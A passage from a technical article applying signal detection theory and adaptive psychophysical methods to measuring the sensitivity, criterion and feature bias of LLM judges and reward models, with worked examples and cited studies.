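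Cacioli tested whether temperature shifts the criterion. Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 trivia questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, giving 168,000 trials. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer. Correct answers counted as signal and wrong ones as noise.

Temperature changed both sensitivity and bias. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.071 to 0.146, depending on the model and question set. Cacioli had decided in advance to treat changes of up to 0.016 as negligible. The criterion c also rose, from about −2.88 to about −1.40, becoming less lenient.

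The models were not more accurate at high temperatures. The base version of Llama 3 answered 59% of the questions from one set correctly at a temperature of 0.1 and only 34% at 2.0. According to Cacioli, a higher temperature spread out the log-probabilities, which widened the gap between correct and wrong answers. The models also generated different answers, which changed the trials that counted as signal.

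Cacioli also tried to shift the criterion with instructions to be more liberal or more conservative. The conservative instruction moved the criterion by only 0.01 to 0.11 but lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Asking for caution may therefore interfere with the task.

### Unequal variance and z-ROC slopes

The equal-variance model assumes that the evidence for signals and for noise has the same spread. To check this, a researcher can move the cut-off for accepting an answer, record H and F at each position, and plot z(H) against z(F). This plot is called a z-ROC. If the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the signal has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, then:

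z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ)·z(F)

The slope is 1/σ, so a slope of 1 means equal variance and a slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more for signals than for noise. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, typically from 0.52 to 0.84. For Mistral on one question set at a temperature of 1, the slope was 0.57, which implies that the evidence for correct answers had 1.75 times the spread of the evidence for wrong ones. Cacioli attributes this to a model's knowledge being strong for some correct answers and marginal for others. People tend to have a slope of about 0.80 in tests of recognition memory.

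When the variances are unequal, moving only the cut-off changes the d′ of an evaluator that grades one answer at a time, as in Landy's example. Cacioli therefore used the area under the curve and a model that allows unequal variances. Even that model fit imperfectly. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3, the model's estimated ratio was 0.88, but the slope of the plot was 0.63, so the evidence probably did not follow normal distributions.

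### Base rates and option order mainly move the criterion

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested the same assumption without letting the models generate anything that could change the evidence. Six open-weight base models and the assistants made from them by post-training judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. For each text, Laubrock calculated the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers. The noise in d′ was the variation of this difference across texts, and c measured where zero fell on that scale.

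Laubrock tried to shift the criterion by adding a sentence saying that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. Raising the stated percentage from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both percentages, so the criterion could not move. The table shows the average size of the changes, regardless of direction.

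| Change to the prompt | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts, 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the two answer options | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Presence of any base-rate sentence | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, but not all of them were due to chance. The confidence interval for the change between 20% and 80% excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons. The fairest test is probably the 14 comparisons where the model gave a mix of answers at both percentages. The criterion moved reliably in all 14, while d′ moved reliably in only three and changed by 0.10 on average. However, many of these models judged authorship at around chance level, so the result may not hold for evaluators that discriminate well.

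Results for individual texts suggest why the separation was only approximate. Adding the same amount to the evidence for every text moves the criterion but doesn't change the order of the texts. The sentence had nearly this effect in base models, but in post-trained models it often affected some texts much more than others, which can change their order and therefore d′.

An ideal observer who accepted the sentence as true would shift the log-odds of every text by ln(16), or 2.77. The base models shifted them by 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models shifted them by 3.67 to 10.93. The size of the shift also depended on the sentence's wording.

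### Moving the criterion of models that decide whether to act

Dong and colleagues built a test called FlipAct, which asks whether using a tool is wise in a particular situation. A rule calculates a score, ΔU, for how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal. For example, a humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. "Yes" is correct if the score is above zero. For 44 open models, the researchers then fitted

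P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

where the slope a measures sensitivity and the crossing point τ is the score at which the fitted probability is one half. A positive τ means the model is reluctant to act. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10, so models of the same size can lean in opposite directions.

The team moved the crossing point by steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations. They then trained an unsteered copy of each model to reproduce the steered model's answers, a process called distillation. In a separate experiment, they trained the original models on the correct answers. The table gives a and τ on questions held out from training.

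| Model | Original a, τ | After distillation | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, +2.33 | 0.55, −2.11 | 1.09, −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, +1.88 | 0.73, +0.86 | 1.22, +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36, +2.17 | 0.35, +0.30 | 1.56, −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59, +3.47 | 0.42, +0.19 | 1.16, +0.08 |

Distillation moved the crossing point without a statistically significant change in slope. For two of the models, Dong and colleagues could rule out a change in slope larger than 0.12. For Qwen3-8B and Mistral-24B, the data were too uncertain to show that the slope had stayed the same. Training on correct answers changed both the crossing point and the slope.

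FlipAct's measures need careful interpretation. The models responded to whether the score was positive or negative but hardly to its size, so their curves looked more like steps than smooth slopes. In 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined crossing points, the observed rate of "Yes" never reached one half, so τ came from the fitted curve alone. Apparent reluctance to act can also be a preference for the word "No". Reversing the question, so that "No" meant acting, showed that this preference explained most of the apparent reluctance in 4 of 16 models.

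The crossing point also mixes criterion and sensitivity. Across models, τ closely followed c divided by d′ rather than c. The point of subjective equality in a forced-choice test mixes them too, because it is the bias γ divided by the slope β. If training doubled β for the judge of the water shut-off notices and left γ unchanged, polite padding would make up for only 1.5 missing facts instead of three. A tester therefore needs to report the slope as well, to show whether the preference for the feature has changed.

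### Why the results differ

Cacioli's results don't contradict Laubrock's. Cacioli varied temperature, which changed the answers the models generated, and therefore changed both the evidence and which trials were correct. Laubrock kept the texts fixed and varied the stated base rate, which changed how the models turned the texts into a judgment. A stated base rate is therefore closer than temperature to the payoffs and instructions of a human experiment.

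Temperature would act differently on an LLM judge that compares two fixed answers and replies with one word, because it divides the log-odds of the two replies by T. In the graded model, this divides β, γ and the slot term b by T. If the judge of the water notices sampled its verdicts this way, raising T from 1 to 2 would double its threshold from two missing facts to four, and it would pick the first of two equally good notices 55% of the time instead of 60%. The padding would still make up for three missing facts, because β and γ would shrink by the same factor. Temperature is therefore a poor way to change only an LLM judge's criterion.

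Overall, the evidence supports measuring sensitivity and criterion separately, but not treating them as independent parts of a model. They are easiest to distinguish when a change adds about the same amount to the evidence on every trial.

### What carries over to scalar reward models

All three experiments tested language models that answered questions or made judgments, not scalar reward models. Their main results did not come from choices between two written answers. Option order and sampling temperature also have no direct counterpart in a scalar reward model.

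Sensitivity and bias are necessarily separate when a developer uses a reward model to filter answers by a cut-off score. If the developer raises the cut-off from 7 to 8, the criterion (the measure of bias) changes, but the scores and their order stay the same, and so does the area under the ROC curve (the measure of sensitivity).

Feature bias is harder to separate from sensitivity. Subtracting a length penalty changes the gap in scores between a long and a short answer and can reverse the choice. It can also raise d′ across pairs of mixed length, as in the example where d′ rose from 1.0 to 1.41 once length no longer added noise. Retraining the model to remove the bias may also change its response to quality, since training on correct answers moved both the slope and the crossing point in FlipAct.

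Another of Laubrock's experiments suggests that such effects may differ between kinds of text. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to one language model's training data. The model's d′ on unseen news texts was 4.28 with the added judgments and −0.30 without them. On short chat messages, its d′ with the added judgments was −0.58, which is worse than chance. Reward models also learn from labelled examples, so a tester should measure sensitivity and feature bias again after retraining, on each kind of text the model will score.

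## How are pairs of answers built so that only one thing differs?

To attribute a reward model's choice to quality, a tester has to vary quality by a known amount, keep other features the same, and establish which answer is better without relying on that model. Keeping other features the same is harder with text than with physical objects. An experimenter can make a weight ten grams heavier without changing its size or colour, but adding a fact to an answer also adds words and may change the tone or layout.

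The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing two words can make a claim go beyond its evidence, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave the claim as it was. The effect also depends on the criterion. Making an answer more formal should affect its score for tone but not its score for accuracy.

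### Adding one requirement at a time

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges with ladders of answers for ten tasks. Each task had five requirements in a fixed order. The answer at level 1 met the first requirement, level 2 met the first two, and so on. For the notice about a water shut-off, level 1 might give only the date, level 2 the date and the hours, and level 3 the telephone number as well. Each answer meets all the requirements that the one below it meets, so the tester never has to decide whether a missing date is worse than a missing telephone number.

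Only the checklist determines which answer counts as better, and other features can still vary with the level. Usami and colleagues made the longer answer in each pair at most 7.3% longer than the shorter one. But when the answers differed by five requirements, the better one was four words shorter in all ten tasks, so a judge that always picked the shorter answer would have chosen correctly in all of those pairs.

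A graded series of texts can also start with a good text and get progressively worse. *DHP Benchmark* (2024) tests LLM judges on texts damaged in this way, from small character errors to major changes in whole sentences.

### Planting an error by a fixed rule

A simple program can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If a solution to a maths problem contains the number 128, the program might change it to 129 or 182. Because the program inserts the error, the tester knows which version is wrong without relying on another model's judgment.

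In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) edited 720 correct solutions this way. One edit changed a number in the middle of the reasoning, but never one that appeared in the question or the final answer. Another replaced the final answer with a wrong answer close to the correct one. A third put the same wrong answer everywhere the correct one had appeared, so that the reasoning agreed with the final answer. Three LLM judges then accepted or rejected each version separately, so this was not a forced choice, although the same edits could supply pairs for one.

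| Version of the solution | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong final answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The judges hardly reacted to a wrong number in the reasoning. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 also accepted a wrong answer more often when the reasoning agreed with it, although that version contained more errors. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mostly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, which a test with only one kind of error could not have shown.

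The team did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, so some edits may have introduced only harmless errors. A fourth edit deleted the last quarter of the reasoning, which left a visible break in the text. It lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points, and the break may have caused part of that drop. A fixed rule therefore determines what changes in the text, but not how much worse the answer becomes.

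For short programs, a computer can also check whether a change to the code alters what the program does. Usami and colleagues made 96 small coding tasks, each with a reference program, a differently written program that does the same thing, and a faulty one. They ran the programs on all 51,960 permitted inputs. The two correct programs always gave the same output, and every faulty program failed on at least one input. Each task therefore supplies a pair with a known winner and a null pair, but the tasks cover only simple programs with a limited range of inputs.

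### Small edits that people have checked

Most answers can't be checked by running them, so people often have to confirm which one is correct. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on pairs of answers, some of which differ by a single word. In one pair, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the other has "entanglement" instead. A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. For factual questions like this one, a language model inserted the errors. People then checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered version contained the error, and the team dropped any prompt that failed either check.

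Chen and colleagues used small edits to test whether LLM judges detect that a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, "The method may improve forecasts in this basin" becomes broader if "this basin" changes to "all basins", and firmer if "may improve" changes to "improves". One family of language models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and a third acted as the judges. Three human annotators decided whether the claim had become broader or firmer, without knowing which version was the edit. Before collecting labels, the team decided to exclude any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. At least two of the three annotators confirmed the intended direction for 246 of the 288 edits that were supposed to change a claim.

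Making a sentence longer without changing its claim proved harder. Agreement was only 69% for padding and 40% for added explanatory detail, so the team excluded both. Some of the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. In a first batch of 46 lengthened sentences, most annotators thought the claim had changed in 67% of cases. Automatically blocking such phrases reduced this to 11%. Even then, one annotator thought that adding detail changed the claim in 32 of 46 sentences, while the other two almost never thought so. Tests of length bias need a similar check, because padding that is meant to be empty may contain something an evaluator is right to reward or penalise.

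### Choosing pairs of similar length

A tester can select existing pairs of similar length instead of editing answers. Usami and colleagues took 102 pairs from *RewardBench 2* (2025) in which the answers differed in length by at most 20 words and 25%, with a median difference of 6.5 words. The results apply only to prompts that have such pairs, and the size of the quality difference between the answers is unknown.

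Matching only the average length of answers controls for length less well than matching each pair. One subset of *RewardBench* (2024) takes its better and worse answers to 95 prompts from two language models whose answers have similar average lengths, but the two answers to any one prompt can still differ greatly in length.

### Rewriting one feature with RATE

To measure feature bias, a tester has to change the feature and keep the quality the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They used the resulting pairs to test both reward models and LLM judges.

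It is hard to change an answer's length without changing anything else. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer names three benefits of exercise. The long one also mentions jogging and cycling, recommends 30 minutes a day and refers to cortisol, so an evaluator could prefer it for its information. The researchers therefore asked people to choose between the answers in 100 pairs for each feature and compared the evaluators' choices with people's, so they didn't have to assume that the two answers were equally good.

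They made the pairs with a method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed for reward models. For an answer that has the feature, it works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the answer to remove the feature, with instructions to change nothing else.
2. The language model rewrites the result to put the feature back.
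3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the tester subtracts the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.
4. The tester averages these differences over many answers.

For an answer that lacks the feature, the language model first adds it and then removes it from the new version. The tester compares these two rewrites and leaves out the original. Since the model has rewritten both, both should contain the other changes it tends to make when rewriting.

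Reber and colleagues tested whether starting a film review with a vowel changed its score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had a language model rewrite them. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. The first rewrite started with a consonant, "Great to see some", and scored −5.6 because the language model had also corrected the typos. The second rewrite started with a vowel again, "It was great to see some", and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

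The reason is simple if the score is a sum of two parts:

score = g(W) + h(s)

W is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and s stands for everything else that the rewriter may change. If s follows the same distribution in both rewrites, the average difference between them is

[g(1) + E h(s)] − [g(0) + E h(s)] = g(1) − g(0)

where E h(s) is the average of h(s) over rewrites. The original has its own value, s₀, so comparing it with a single rewrite would add an error of h(s₀) − E h(s).

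The side effects cancel only on average. In a single pair, one rewrite may still be clearer than the other. When a tester counts choices instead of averaging scores, these differences act as noise. The noise tends to pull the choice rate towards one half, making a feature bias look weaker.

### When the side effects do not cancel

The side effects cancel only if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the rewriter adds facts whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, the longer version always contains more facts. RATE then counts the value of those extra facts as an effect of length.

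The same problem can arise when changing tone. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a request for a negative tone changed "able to" to "unable to" in a description of what a degree in criminal justice can do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039 and returned to 0.109 when the tone became positive again. The reward model may have been reacting to the reversed meaning as well as the tone.

For the side effects to cancel, they and the feature must also add separately to the score, without interacting. Suppose a reward model gives a higher score for a friendly tone only in answers without typos, and the rewriter corrects typos. RATE then measures the effect of tone on corrected text, which overstates the effect on the original answers.

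The feature doesn't meaningfully apply to some answers. When Reber and colleagues changed the tone of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the resulting question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They inspected the rewrites and used only datasets where the feature made sense throughout.

Rewrites can be imperfect. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for correcting LLM judges with rewritten answers, separates the intended change from accidental changes to quality and other features. It requires only that the accidental changes have small effects compared with the intended one.

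### Checking RATE against known effects

The film-review test has a known answer, since starting with a vowel should hardly affect the score. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, both a simple comparison of average scores and a comparison of the originals with single rewrites showed a growing penalty for the vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

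In a second check, a classifier that rates how positive a text is replaced the reward model. Its ratings should not depend on length. The reviews were selected so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. The simple comparison showed a strong effect of length, the single rewrites showed a small negative effect that grew, and RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

In both checks, the rewriter's main side effects were largely unrelated to the feature, which is the situation RATE handles best. The checks therefore don't show that RATE can separate length from information. On ordinary reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did, but the true effect in those models is unknown.

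### Surface clues to the right answer

Even when pairs are labeled correctly, an evaluator can sometimes pick the better answer without judging its quality. If all the better answers come from a model that writes briefly and all the worse ones from a wordier model, an evaluator can score well by choosing the shorter answer.

Chen and colleagues audited five public datasets for validating evaluators. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The predictors correctly predicted 55% to 67% of the labels in the four datasets that contain pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, rates answers individually. The last column of the table gives each accuracy as d′, calculated as √2 · z(accuracy).

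| Dataset | Labels recovered from surface features | Equivalent d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% | 0.17 |
| *RewardBench* | 62.4% | 0.45 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 62.4% | 0.45 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% | 0.64 |

An evaluator with a d′ of 0.45 on RewardBench may have no sensitivity to quality. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's length control was supposed to keep the better answer no longer than the worse one. Instead, it replaced an advantage for long answers with one for short answers. In the released pairs, the better answer was longer only 40.3% of the time, so always choosing the shorter answer is correct on 59.7% of pairs.

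RM-Bench came closest to chance. Liu and colleagues wrote each correct and each wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt, and across the nine, style does not predict which answer is correct. Length still predicts it slightly, because among the detailed answers to factual questions, the wrong ones averaged 406 tokens (words or parts of words) and the correct ones 351.

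MT-Bench had the highest figure even though its labels come from human votes. Chen and colleagues had expected human labels to be harder to predict from surface features than labels that follow from how an answer was produced. They could not tell whether their account of leakage is incomplete or whether human preference in this dataset is largely a preference about length. They also argue that the predictor must be given pairs if the evaluator is, because a clue can be hidden when answers are examined singly. Using pairs made a modest difference on MT-Bench, where the predictors scored 0.30 with single answers and 0.35 with pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

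### Artificial and natural pairs

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues object that deliberately damaged answers introduce their own bias and don't resemble the answers a reward model scores during training. A language model in training is more likely to misunderstand the question or make several related mistakes than to write a perfect solution with one digit changed, and a reward model may handle those mistakes better or worse than planted ones. Using several language models to write the answers may not solve this. *RMGAP*, which uses seven, acknowledges that their texts may still share patterns that human writing lacks.

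Frick and colleagues instead collected 16,038 human votes on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. They also sampled 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check.

Natural pairs are more realistic, but they can't show why an evaluator chose an answer, because the answers differ in many ways at once. In Frick and colleagues' results, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, apparently a rule that favours longer answers, agreed with human votes on hard prompts 59.8% of the time. Five trained reward models did worse. On answers that a program had checked, the baseline averaged only 46%. A reward model that agrees with people about 60% of the time on the hard prompts might therefore be responding to quality or just to length.

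For maths and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several solutions from one language model and paired a correct one with a wrong one, using known answers or automatic tests to tell them apart. The model made the mistakes itself, and the correct and wrong maths solutions were almost equally long, both averaging 720 tokens in the fully formatted style. But the tester doesn't control the size of the mistake, so these pairs can't supply the horizontal axis of a psychometric function.

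A tester can use artificial pairs to show that a feature causes a preference, and natural pairs to check whether that preference helps to predict choices between ordinary answers.

### Does quality have equal steps?

In the graded model from earlier, each missing fact lowers quality by the same amount, even though some facts may matter more to a resident than others. The size of an edit doesn't provide a unit of quality either, since changing 128 to 129 can damage a calculation as much as changing it to 182.

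Researchers sometimes make a graded scale by repeated rewriting. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) started from a neutral answer and had a language model make it more flattering three times and less flattering three times. They were studying a language model's internal workings, but the same seven levels could be used to test an evaluator. An LLM judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.887 with the levels, where 1 would mean the same order. Rank correlation doesn't measure spacing, so the steps could still differ greatly in size. The judge also rated many of the "neutral" answers as flattering, so the midpoint was uncertain too.

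Thurstone's method can estimate the spacing between levels. If people prefer level 2 to level 1 as often as they prefer level 3 to level 2, the method treats the two steps as equal. But the spacing depends on who chooses. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used a related method to build two scales of hate speech, one from human ratings and one from language models' ratings. The comments were in much the same order on both scales, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but some of the items used to rate them had different positions.

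A tester who knows only the order of the levels can still calculate H, F, d′ and slot bias, which require only a label for the better answer in each pair. The tester can also check whether accuracy rises as answers move further apart on the ladder. If one evaluator reliably prefers level 8 to level 7, and another reliably prefers level 8 only when the alternative is level 6, the first is more sensitive on that part of the ladder, however large the steps are.

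Conclusions about amounts need more care. A tester can report that a padded notice with five particular facts is chosen as often as a plain one with all eight. "Padding is worth three facts" is a stronger claim, because it implies that removing any three facts would give the same result. To support it, the tester would have to remove different sets of three facts and find that the two notices are still chosen about equally often. A threshold of two facts may not be twice a threshold of one, and a curve that steepens halfway up the ladder may reflect one important fact instead of a change in the evaluator's sensitivity.

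## How does a staircase find the difference at which an evaluator starts to fail?

A ladder of answers supplies pairs at many levels of difficulty, but trials at most of those levels add little to an estimate of the threshold. An evaluator that starts to fail at a difference of two planted errors will almost always choose correctly at eight, so a hundred trials at eight would mostly confirm the obvious. A staircase concentrates trials near the threshold by using the evaluator's earlier choices to set the difficulty of the next pair:

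1. Start with an easy pair.
2. Make the next pair harder after correct choices and easier after a wrong one.
3. Note each reversal, which is a level where the run changes direction.
4. Stop after a set number of reversals and average the levels of the last ones.

### A run of twelve trials

Suppose each pair consists of a correct answer and a copy with one to eight planted errors, so that more errors make an easier pair. The tester uses a rule called two-down one-up. Two correct choices in a row lower the number of errors by one, and a single wrong choice raises it by one. To get near the threshold quickly, the tester starts with bigger steps and lowers the number by two after every correct choice until the first wrong one. An LLM judge might produce this run:

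| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Choice | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Reversal | | | | yes | | yes | | yes | | | yes | yes |

The judge first chooses wrongly on trial 4, so the number of planted errors rises from two to three. Two correct choices at three errors bring it back down to two. The judge is right on trial 7, but one correct choice isn't enough to make the next pair harder, so trial 8 also has two errors, and this time the judge is wrong. Over the whole run, the direction reverses at 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3 errors. The tester drops the first reversal, because it depends heavily on the starting level, and averages the other four to get a threshold of 3.0 planted errors.

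Four reversals give only a rough estimate. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971), the standard account of these rules, recommends running at least six or eight reversals and averaging an even number of them to reduce bias.

### Where each rule settles

An evaluator that is correct with probability p at some level makes two correct choices in a row with probability p². Levitt explains that a two-down one-up run tends towards the level where the next move is equally likely to be up or down. At that level, p² = 0.5, so p is √0.5, or 0.707. If the rule requires three correct choices in a row before moving down, p³ = 0.5 and p is 0.794.

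The simplest rule reduces the difference by one step after every correct choice and increases it by one step after every wrong one, so it balances where p = 0.5. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* points out that this is chance performance in a forced choice. The run would therefore drift towards pairs with no difference. The rule can instead find a point of subjective equality. With the water shut-off notices, the tester would remove a fact from the padded notice whenever the evaluator chose it, and restore one whenever the evaluator chose the plain notice. For the evaluator in the earlier example, the run would settle at three missing facts.

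No rule of Levitt's type settles at exactly 75%. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, reached 75% by making the step up larger than the step down. If p is the probability of a correct choice, the staircase settles where p times the step down equals (1 − p) times the step up. When the step up is three times the step down, p = 3(1 − p), so p is 0.75. In Kaernbach's simulations, this rule needed about 10% fewer trials than two-down one-up for the same precision.

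A jump of three errors is large on a ladder with only eight levels. Kaernbach mentions a variant for cases where small steps are hard to produce. The run moves up one step after every wrong choice but down one step after only a third of the correct choices, picked at random. This also settles at 75% correct.

The last column of the table applies each rule to an evaluator that has no slot bias, no lapses, and a 75% threshold of two missing facts.

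| Rule | Balance | Correct choices | Threshold found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-down one-up | p² = 0.5 | 70.7% | 1.6 facts |
| Weighted, up three and down one | p = 3(1 − p) | 75% | 2.0 facts |
| Three-down one-up | p³ = 0.5 | 79.4% | 2.5 facts |

Thresholds from different rules are therefore not comparable without a conversion, and the conversion depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Step size and the number of reversals

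Small steps can keep a run near its easy starting point, even though they look more precise. According to Levitt, a first step twice the ideal size reduces the procedure's efficiency by about 25%, while a first step half the ideal size can eliminate nearly all of it.

Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, simulated two-down one-up staircases for an observer with a true threshold of 10. Each run started at 30 and changed the level by about 12% per step. The average estimate was 16.8 after 10 reversals, 14.1 after 20 and 10.6 after 100. Doubling the step size on a logarithmic scale lowered the average estimate after 20 reversals to 12.0, but individual estimates varied slightly more.

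The estimate also depended on the slope of the observer's curve. With a shallow curve, the average after 20 reversals was 19.3, almost double the true value, and with a steep one it was 10.2. Two evaluators with the same threshold could therefore get different estimates from the same short staircase. A three-down one-up rule was more accurate, at 10.3 after 20 reversals, but it took an average of 146 trials instead of 67.

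### QUEST and QUEST+

A staircase sets the next level from only the last few choices, whereas QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, uses every choice so far. QUEST keeps a list of possible thresholds with a probability for each. After each trial, it multiplies each probability by the chance that an evaluator with that threshold would have made the observed choice, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

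Suppose the threshold is one, two or four planted errors, each equally likely at first, and an evaluator with threshold T chooses correctly with probability σ(1.10·x/T) when the difference is x errors. At a difference of four errors, the three possible evaluators would be right 99%, 90% and 75% of the time. One trial at that difference changes the probabilities as follows:

| Possible threshold | Before the trial | After a correct choice | After a wrong choice |
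|---|---|---|---|
| 1 error | 33% | 37% | 3% |
| 2 errors | 33% | 34% | 28% |
| 4 errors | 33% | 28% | 69% |

A correct choice changes little, because all three evaluators would probably have made it. A wrong choice almost rules out the lowest threshold.

QUEST estimates only the threshold and assumes that the slope is known. *QUEST+* (Watson, 2017) extends it to any number of unknown quantities, stimulus features and possible responses. It also chooses the next pair differently, by picking the one with the lowest expected entropy. Entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, measures uncertainty and is zero when one possibility is certain. For each available pair, QUEST+ calculates what the probabilities would be after each possible choice, then averages the resulting entropies, weighted by how likely each choice is.

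In the example, the entropy before the trial is 1.58 bits. The expected entropy after the trial is 1.53 bits for a pair with two errors, 1.51 for four and 1.54 for eight, so QUEST+ would choose the pair with four. The reductions are small because a single forced choice contains little information, so even an efficient method needs dozens of trials.

Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, built a forced-choice version that also estimates slot bias. Each possibility on its list combines a threshold at d′ = 1, a steepness and a criterion. The method records whether the observer chose the first or second stimulus, not just whether the choice was correct, and sets both the strength of the stronger stimulus and its slot. A tester could use QUEST+ in a similar way to estimate β, γ and b in the graded model by varying missing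 facts, padding and order together.

### How the methods compare

Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018), in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, compared six methods by simulating 60 forced-choice trials with each, on observers with 240 combinations of threshold and slope. They scored the estimates on a scale where 1 is perfect. A fixed grid, with five trials at each of 12 levels, scored 0.72 for thresholds, while the three best adaptive methods scored about 0.88. The Ψ method, a Bayesian forerunner of QUEST+, also gave the best slope estimates, scoring 0.85 against the grid's 0.72. The simulated observers never lapsed, which favours adaptive methods, because a chance mistake can lead them to test the wrong levels.

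Short adaptive runs have performed less well in tests on people. *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022) compared 64 trials of QUEST+ with about 180 trials on a fixed grid, in judgments of size, tilt and timing. The average points of subjective equality did not differ significantly between methods. But the just noticeable differences from QUEST+ were 22%, 28% and 37% smaller than the grid's, so QUEST+ probably made people look more sensitive than they were. Paire and colleagues suggest that more trials or better starting assumptions might correct this. Rinderknecht and colleagues found a similar error in simulation, where all six methods overestimated slopes after 60 trials. A short adaptive run is therefore better suited to locating a point on the curve than to measuring its slope.

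The threshold estimate also depends on how the tester analyses the trials. In *Psychophysics with children*, Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018) had children and adults judge which of two patterns moved faster. QUEST's final estimate of the threshold averaged 1.75 degrees per second, while a curve fitted afterwards to the same trials gave 0.93. In simulations, most of the gap came from the slope that QUEST had assumed. A tester who doesn't yet know an evaluator's slope should therefore use the adaptive method to choose the pairs, then fit the full curve to all the trials.

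### Slot bias raises the threshold

Putting the better answer first in a random half of the trials does not remove the effect of slot bias on a staircase. Let x be the quality difference in units of the noise in the comparison, so that x is d′/√2. An unbiased LLM judge is correct with probability Φ(x), which reaches 0.707 at an x of 0.54. Now suppose another judge has the same sensitivity but a criterion c of −1, which means it chooses the first of two equally good answers 84% of the time. This judge is correct with probability Φ(x + 1) when the better answer comes first and Φ(x − 1) when it comes second. A two-down one-up run settles where the average of the two is 0.707:

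½[Φ(x + 1) + Φ(x − 1)] = 0.707

The solution is an x of about 0.86, 58% higher than 0.54. If d′ grows in proportion to the number of planted errors, the staircase's threshold is also 58% higher, even though the judge detects errors just as well.

| Criterion c | Chooses the first of two equal answers | Threshold relative to an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 69% | 1.13 |
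| −1.0 | 84% | 1.58 |
| −1.5 | 93% | 2.37 |

A moderate bias distorts the measured threshold only a little, but the distortion grows quickly as the bias increases. Showing the two answers in a fixed order would make it worse. If the better answer always came second, the judge with a c of −1 would appear to have nearly three times the threshold of an unbiased one. The same judge would be right 84% of the time if the better answer always came first, even with no difference to detect, and the run would end up at the hardest level.

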